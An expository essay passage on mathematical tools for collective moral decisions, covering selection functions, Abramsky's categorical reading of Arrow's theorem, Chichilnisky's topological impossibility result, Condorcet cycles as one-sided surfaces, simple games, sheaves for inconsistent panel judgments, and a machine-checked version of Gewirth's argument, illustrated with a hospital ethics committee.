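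An ordinary payoff table can represent this vote too, as Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Higher-Order Game Theory*. Judge 3 gets a payoff of 1 when her vote matches the verdict and 0 when it doesn't. But someone has to work out the payoffs for every combination of votes, of which there are more than a million with 20 judges, and do it again if the voting rule changes. With selection functions, the rule can be replaced without changing the descriptions of the judges. For example, if the hospital requires all three votes for "permit", Judge 2 can always secure a refusal, and every equilibrium ends in "forbid". This rule removes the conformist's power, but it also favours refusal.

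A selection function can also combine goals. Suppose a member's first concern is to prevent treatment without consent, and her second is to agree with her colleagues. Her selection function returns the votes that serve both goals or, if there are none, the votes that serve the first. Hedges and colleagues build the players in a game about a couple's evening out in this way. Such functions give people a usable procedure because, as they point out, programmers can write them directly in languages such as Haskell.

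Selection functions can also represent judges who care about more than the verdict. For example, a judge may refuse to vote for a treatment she thinks wrong, even when her vote can't change the result, because she cares about what she herself does. Many deontologists would understand her. A selection function can represent her by always returning "forbid". If we instead attach payoffs only to verdicts, we assume that she is indifferent between two votes that lead to the same verdict.

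The difference affects which outcomes count as stable. If all three judges are conformists, only the two unanimous combinations are equilibria by the definition above. If we ask only whether each judge accepts the verdict, and ignore how she voted, all eight combinations count as stable.

Higher-order mathematics has also produced new theorems. *A generalization of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (Hedges, 2013) extends John Nash's result that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise. *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) deals with games in which players move in turn, and characterises when a standard way of combining selection functions finds plans that stay acceptable at every stage. These theorems are about games and become relevant to ethics only when someone interprets the players' goals as moral ones. The vote above needed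 neither theorem, because a committee could work out without them that the third vote decides when the other two cancel out.

### Abramsky's account of Arrow's theorem

Suppose the hospital drops the lottery from its list of triage policies after the committee has voted. It could cross the lottery off the committee's final ranking, or cross it off each member's ballot and combine the shortened ballots. It seems reasonable to want the same result either way.

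The Borda count fails this test. With the 23 voters who ranked A, B and C, it put C just above B. If we cross A off the final ranking, C is still above B. But if we cross A off the ballots before counting, B ranks above C, because 13 voters prefer B to C and only 10 prefer C to B.

Now suppose every member hands in a photocopy of the same ballot. It also seems reasonable that the combined ranking should match that ballot.

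Abramsky (2014), in *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory*, shows that Arrow's theorem is about these two requirements. With at least three options and a finite group, the only rules that meet both are those that pick one member and always return her ballot. The "arrow theory" in his title is category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. If p stands for everyone's ballots, σ for the rule, and |A for crossing off everything except the options in A, the first requirement is

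σ(p|A) = σ(p)|A

Category theorists call a map with this property *natural*. Here, naturality is equivalent to Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the photocopy requirement corresponds to the Pareto principle. A dictatorship is a *projection*, a map that returns one fixed member's ballot.

Abramsky compares this with a well-known fact about computer programs. A program that receives two items of the same unknown type, cannot inspect them, and must return an item of that type has no basis for choosing between them. It can only always return the first or always return the second. In Arrow's setting, the two requirements similarly prevent the rule from using the content of the policies. The rule can use only who supports which policy, and in the end it has to follow one person.

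The comparison makes Arrow's result less mysterious, but Abramsky doesn't claim a new impossibility theorem. He hoped to find structure shared with results in quantum physics, such as Bell's theorem, that rule out certain theories. He found some, but reports that the arguments differ substantially and calls his paper "modest in its scope". The paper clarifies what independence requires, which may help a hospital's members decide whether they want it, though it doesn't offer them a new voting rule.

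### Chichilnisky and the shape of a space of preferences

Arrow's voters submit rankings, which change in jumps. Around 1980, the economist and mathematician Graciela Chichilnisky studied preferences that vary smoothly and found that the shape of the space of possible preferences can rule out any fair method of combining them.

To see how, suppose two nurses have to agree on a time for a patient's daily injection. Any time of day or night is possible, so their choices lie on a circle, like the rim of a 24-hour clock. They want a rule with three properties:

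- **Continuity:** a slight change in one nurse's choice changes the result only slightly.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which nurse made which choice.
- **Unanimity:** if both choose the same time, that is the result.

They might try the midpoint of the shorter arc between their choices. If the first nurse says 6:00 and the second says 17:59, the midpoint is just before noon. But if the second nurse says 18:01 instead, the shorter arc runs through the night and the midpoint is just after midnight, so a two-minute change moves the injection by about twelve hours.

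No other rule can avoid the problem. If the first nurse's choice stays still while the second's moves once round the clock, a continuous rule brings the result back to where it began, so the result has gone round some whole number of times, d. By anonymity, d is the same if the first choice moves and the second stays still. If both choices go round together, the result must go round 2d times, because we can gradually change this movement into one where the nurses move one after the other, and the number of turns, being whole, can't change gradually. But by unanimity, the result moves with the nurses and goes round once. So 2d = 1, which no whole number satisfies. With n nurses, the equation is nd = 1, so only a group of one can have such a rule.

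In Chichilnisky's setting, people have preferences over combinations of goods. With two goods, a simple preference amounts to the direction someone would most like to move in, and these directions form a circle. She and Geoffrey Heal later proved that, for a broad class of spaces, rules with the three properties exist for groups of every size exactly when the space can shrink continuously to a point. A circle can't shrink this way because it has a hole in the middle.

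This theorem is not a restatement of Arrow's. It also depends on the easily missed assumption that nobody is completely indifferent. Suppose each nurse can choose any point on the clock face, with points nearer the centre meaning that the time matters less to her. The set of choices then has no hole, and averaging the two points has all three properties. If the nurses feel equally strongly about opposite times, the average is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any hour, so they still have to choose one some other way.

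It is less clear how often Chichilnisky's theorem applies to moral judgments. Ratings from 1 to 7 of a treatment lie on a line, which has no hole, so averaging works. To apply the theorem to ethics, one has to show that the relevant moral views form a space with a hole.

### Arrow's theorem in topology

*A topological proof of Terao's generalized Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Okura, 2024) distinguishes Chichilnisky's approach from Yuliy Baryshnikov's. Chichilnisky made the problem itself topological, while Baryshnikov, in the 1990s, kept Arrow's theorem unchanged and used topology only to prove it. Okura likewise uses topology to prove a more general theorem, which Hiroaki Terao had already proved by combinatorial methods.

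Terao represents each yes-or-no question as a flat boundary through a space. The boundaries cut the space into regions, each representing a consistent set of answers. The three comparisons between triage policies produce six regions, one for each ranking. When the questions depend on one another in this way, any rule that treats each question separately and respects unanimity always gives the same answers as one particular person.

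The theorem covers more than rankings, but it doesn't cover the ethics committee's original case. All Terao's boundaries pass through a single point, so every region has another directly opposite it. This means that if a set of answers is consistent, reversing every answer must give another consistent set. That is true of rankings but not of the committee's propositions, where reversing a member's judgments can break the agreed link.

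*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) builds on Baryshnikov's picture to study majority cycles. It starts with statements such as "sickest first is better than benefit first". Any strict ranking of three policies makes three such statements true, so it can be drawn as a triangle with those statements as its corners. The six triangles, one for each possible ranking, join to form a ring. The three statements in the committee's majority cycle form one edge of the ring, and their reverses form the other.

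If "better than" is transitive, each cycle implies the other. If sickest is better than benefit and benefit is better than lottery, then sickest is better than lottery, which belongs to the reverse cycle. The other two reversed statements follow in the same way. Livson and colleagues therefore treat the cycles as one contradiction and glue the two edges of the ring together. The cycles run in opposite directions, so the gluing needs a twist and produces a *Klein bottle*, a closed surface with no distinct inside and outside. If we fill in each cycle with its own triangle before gluing, we get the real projective plane, another one-sided surface.

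Livson and colleagues then restate Arrow's theorem as the claim that any rule that satisfies independence and unanimity and has no dictator has a one-sided surface. But by their definition, a rule that respects unanimity has a one-sided surface exactly when it sometimes produces a cycle. A committee can't use the surface to find out whether its rule can produce cycles, because it would need to know that already to determine which surface the rule has. They call the result a reformulation, not an independent proof.

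Their distinction between two kinds of cycle is more useful. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one other and loses to the third, yet the rules are consistent. A cycle is contradictory only if we assume transitivity. Some moral philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, deny that "better than" is always transitive. If they are right, the committee's cycle could accurately describe how the three policies compare, though the hospital would still have to adopt one of them.

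Researchers have also applied topology to the question of which groups of voters can win. A *simple game* divides all possible coalitions into winning and losing ones, and adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. It follows that every part of a losing coalition also loses. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The Topology of Simple Games*, use this fact to turn voting rules into shapes. Each losing individual is a point, each losing pair is a line, and each losing trio is a filled triangle. For a committee of A, B and C, some familiar rules look like this:

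| Rule | Losing coalitions | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | each member alone | three separate points |
| Unanimity | each member alone, every pair | the outline of a triangle |
| Majority, with a veto for A | each member alone, B with C | a line and a separate point |
| A decides | B alone, C alone, B with C | a line |

Most of the paper translates known facts into this language, but it presents one theorem as new. That theorem uses the holes in these shapes to characterise weighted voting rules that are equivalent to giving everyone one vote. For example, suppose the chair has four votes, her deputy has three and the third member has two, and a proposal needs five. Any two of them can pass it and nobody can pass it alone, so all three have equal power despite their different weights.

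The theorem could help check whether a complicated voting scheme is as unequal as it looks. For three members, though, listing the eight coalitions is quicker. The theorem also concerns only power, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether the chair ought to have more.

### Sheaves and judgments that don't fit together

So far, one committee has judged everything. In a large hospital, different panels may answer different parts of the same moral question, and their combined answers may be inconsistent even if each panel's own answers are consistent.

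*Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems* (Schmid, 2025) describes sheaf theory as a framework for tracking information about parts of a space and determining when the parts can join into a whole. A *presheaf* assigns each region its possible local data and has a rule for restricting data to a smaller region. It is a *sheaf* if data that agree everywhere locally are the same overall, and if local data that agree wherever regions overlap always combine into a whole.

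Suppose a clinical panel, asked only about benefit and consent, finds that the treatment would help and that the patient has consented. A legal panel, asked only about consent and permissibility, finds that she has consented but that treating her is impermissible, perhaps because its members assumed the treatment wouldn't help. Each panel's answers are consistent with the agreed link, and the panels agree about consent, the only question they share. Yet no complete judgment set contains all their answers. The judgments form a presheaf but not a sheaf, because judgments that agree where they overlap can't always be combined.

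Sometimes the problem appears only when we put all the parts together. Suppose three panels each compare two of the triage policies, and their answers form a cycle. Any two of the answers fit into a single ranking, but all three together do not. *Cohomology* measures what stops local data from fitting together, and it is good at detecting this kind of failure around a loop. The standard illustration is the impossible staircase, in which each flight looks normal but someone who keeps climbing returns to the bottom.

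The mathematician Robert Ghrist has suggested that preference cycles involve an obstruction of this sort. According to Livson and colleagues, nobody has yet applied the idea to aggregation in Condorcet's sense. Schmid's work is a research plan for multi-agent AI, mostly about coordination, distributed optimisation and neural networks. The plan has six phases totalling three and a half years, and the second is choosing target applications. The approach is therefore still a proposal for AI systems, and its use for moral judgments so far seems limited to suggestive examples like the two panels.

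The examples show that a hospital's panels can agree on every question they share and still not be coordinated. Any division of the committee's three questions among panels that answer two each can fail in the way described. The hospital could avoid this by having one panel judge benefit and consent and deriving permissibility from its answers, but that is the premise-based procedure, with all its drawbacks.

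### A computer-checked version of Gewirth's ethics

The tools so far describe how judgments combine, whatever the judgments are about. In 2018, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller published a computer-checked version of an argument with moral content, by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from what every agent must accept. Roughly, he argued as follows:

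1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I must therefore regard this purpose as good, at least for me.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. My reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every such agent has it.

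The resulting principle is that we should respect the basic rights of those we affect as well as our own. Gewirth called it the *principle of generic consistency*. Many philosophers reject step 5. They accept that I need freedom but deny that this commits me to claiming a right to it.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which allows statements about all properties or all purposes as well as all individuals. They needed this for claims such as "freedom is necessary for every purpose". They also used HOL to represent a logic of obligation that handles words such as "I", whose meaning depends on the speaker. A related program can search for a small imaginary world in which all the premises are true, and if it finds one, the premises don't contradict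 one another.

The program can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. To complete the proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to write out premises that a reader of Gewirth might supply without noticing, including a variant of the idea that "ought" implies "can". Someone who rejects step 5 can now say exactly which formula she denies. The formalisation gives people a usable procedure and exposes hidden assumptions, but Gewirth had already reached the same conclusion.

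A version for institutions would also have to represent roles, constitutive rules (such as one that makes three raised hands count as an approval), an aggregation rule, and norms about which norms a hospital may adopt. When the hospital has an obligation, it would have to determine who has the duty to act, since a hospital can treat patients only through its staff.

The hardest part may be the word "I" in step 1. If a hospital is an agent with purposes, as List and Pettit's theory suggests, the argument seems to give it a right to its own freedom and well-being. Closing it down could then violate its rights. But List thinks an entity that couldn't be conscious has only the rights that are useful to others. Someone who accepts both Gewirth's argument and List's view would have to add a premise that limits the argument to conscious agents, or explain why an organisation's purposes don't count.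 Isabelle could be used to show what follows from each option, but not to choose between them.

### What would settle the dispute?

Defenders of these tools can point out that abstraction lets people move ideas between fields. For example, Abramsky's comparison of a voting rule with a computer program that can't inspect its inputs helps explain both, though the two seem to have little in common. Machine-checked proofs may also matter more as institutions grow, because a person can check a committee of three by hand but not hundreds of AI agents whose rules change every week.

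The sceptic can reply that the new theorems are about games, shapes and coalitions, and that ethics comes in only when someone attaches moral labels to them. The most useful lessons can also be stated in plain language, as the examples of the conformist judge and the two panels show. And a "verified" ethical theory might impress a hospital's managers so much that they stop questioning its premises.

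The point about labels is too broad, because it would also rule out Arrow's theorem, which is about rankings of any kind but still changed how people think about collective moral choice. Jiang and Naumov's work on higher-order responsibility includes a new theorem about when somebody must be answerable, which shows that a higher-order idea can produce a morally interesting result. But that theorem needed only games in which agents move in turn, so it gives little support for using categories or sheaves.

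A better test would be a problem that institutions have but can't yet solve. Suppose a hospital group has fifty committees, each answering a few of several hundred linked moral questions. Given the links between the questions and a list of which committee answers what, we could use a useful theorem to determine whether committees that agree wherever they overlap could still contradict one another overall. We could also use it to find the smallest change to the division of work that prevents this.

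If sheaf theory produced such a result, the sceptic should try to match it with ordinary logic. The sheaves would be unnecessary if her proof were just as simple and her program just as fast. Otherwise, the hospital group would have a good reason to learn some topology.
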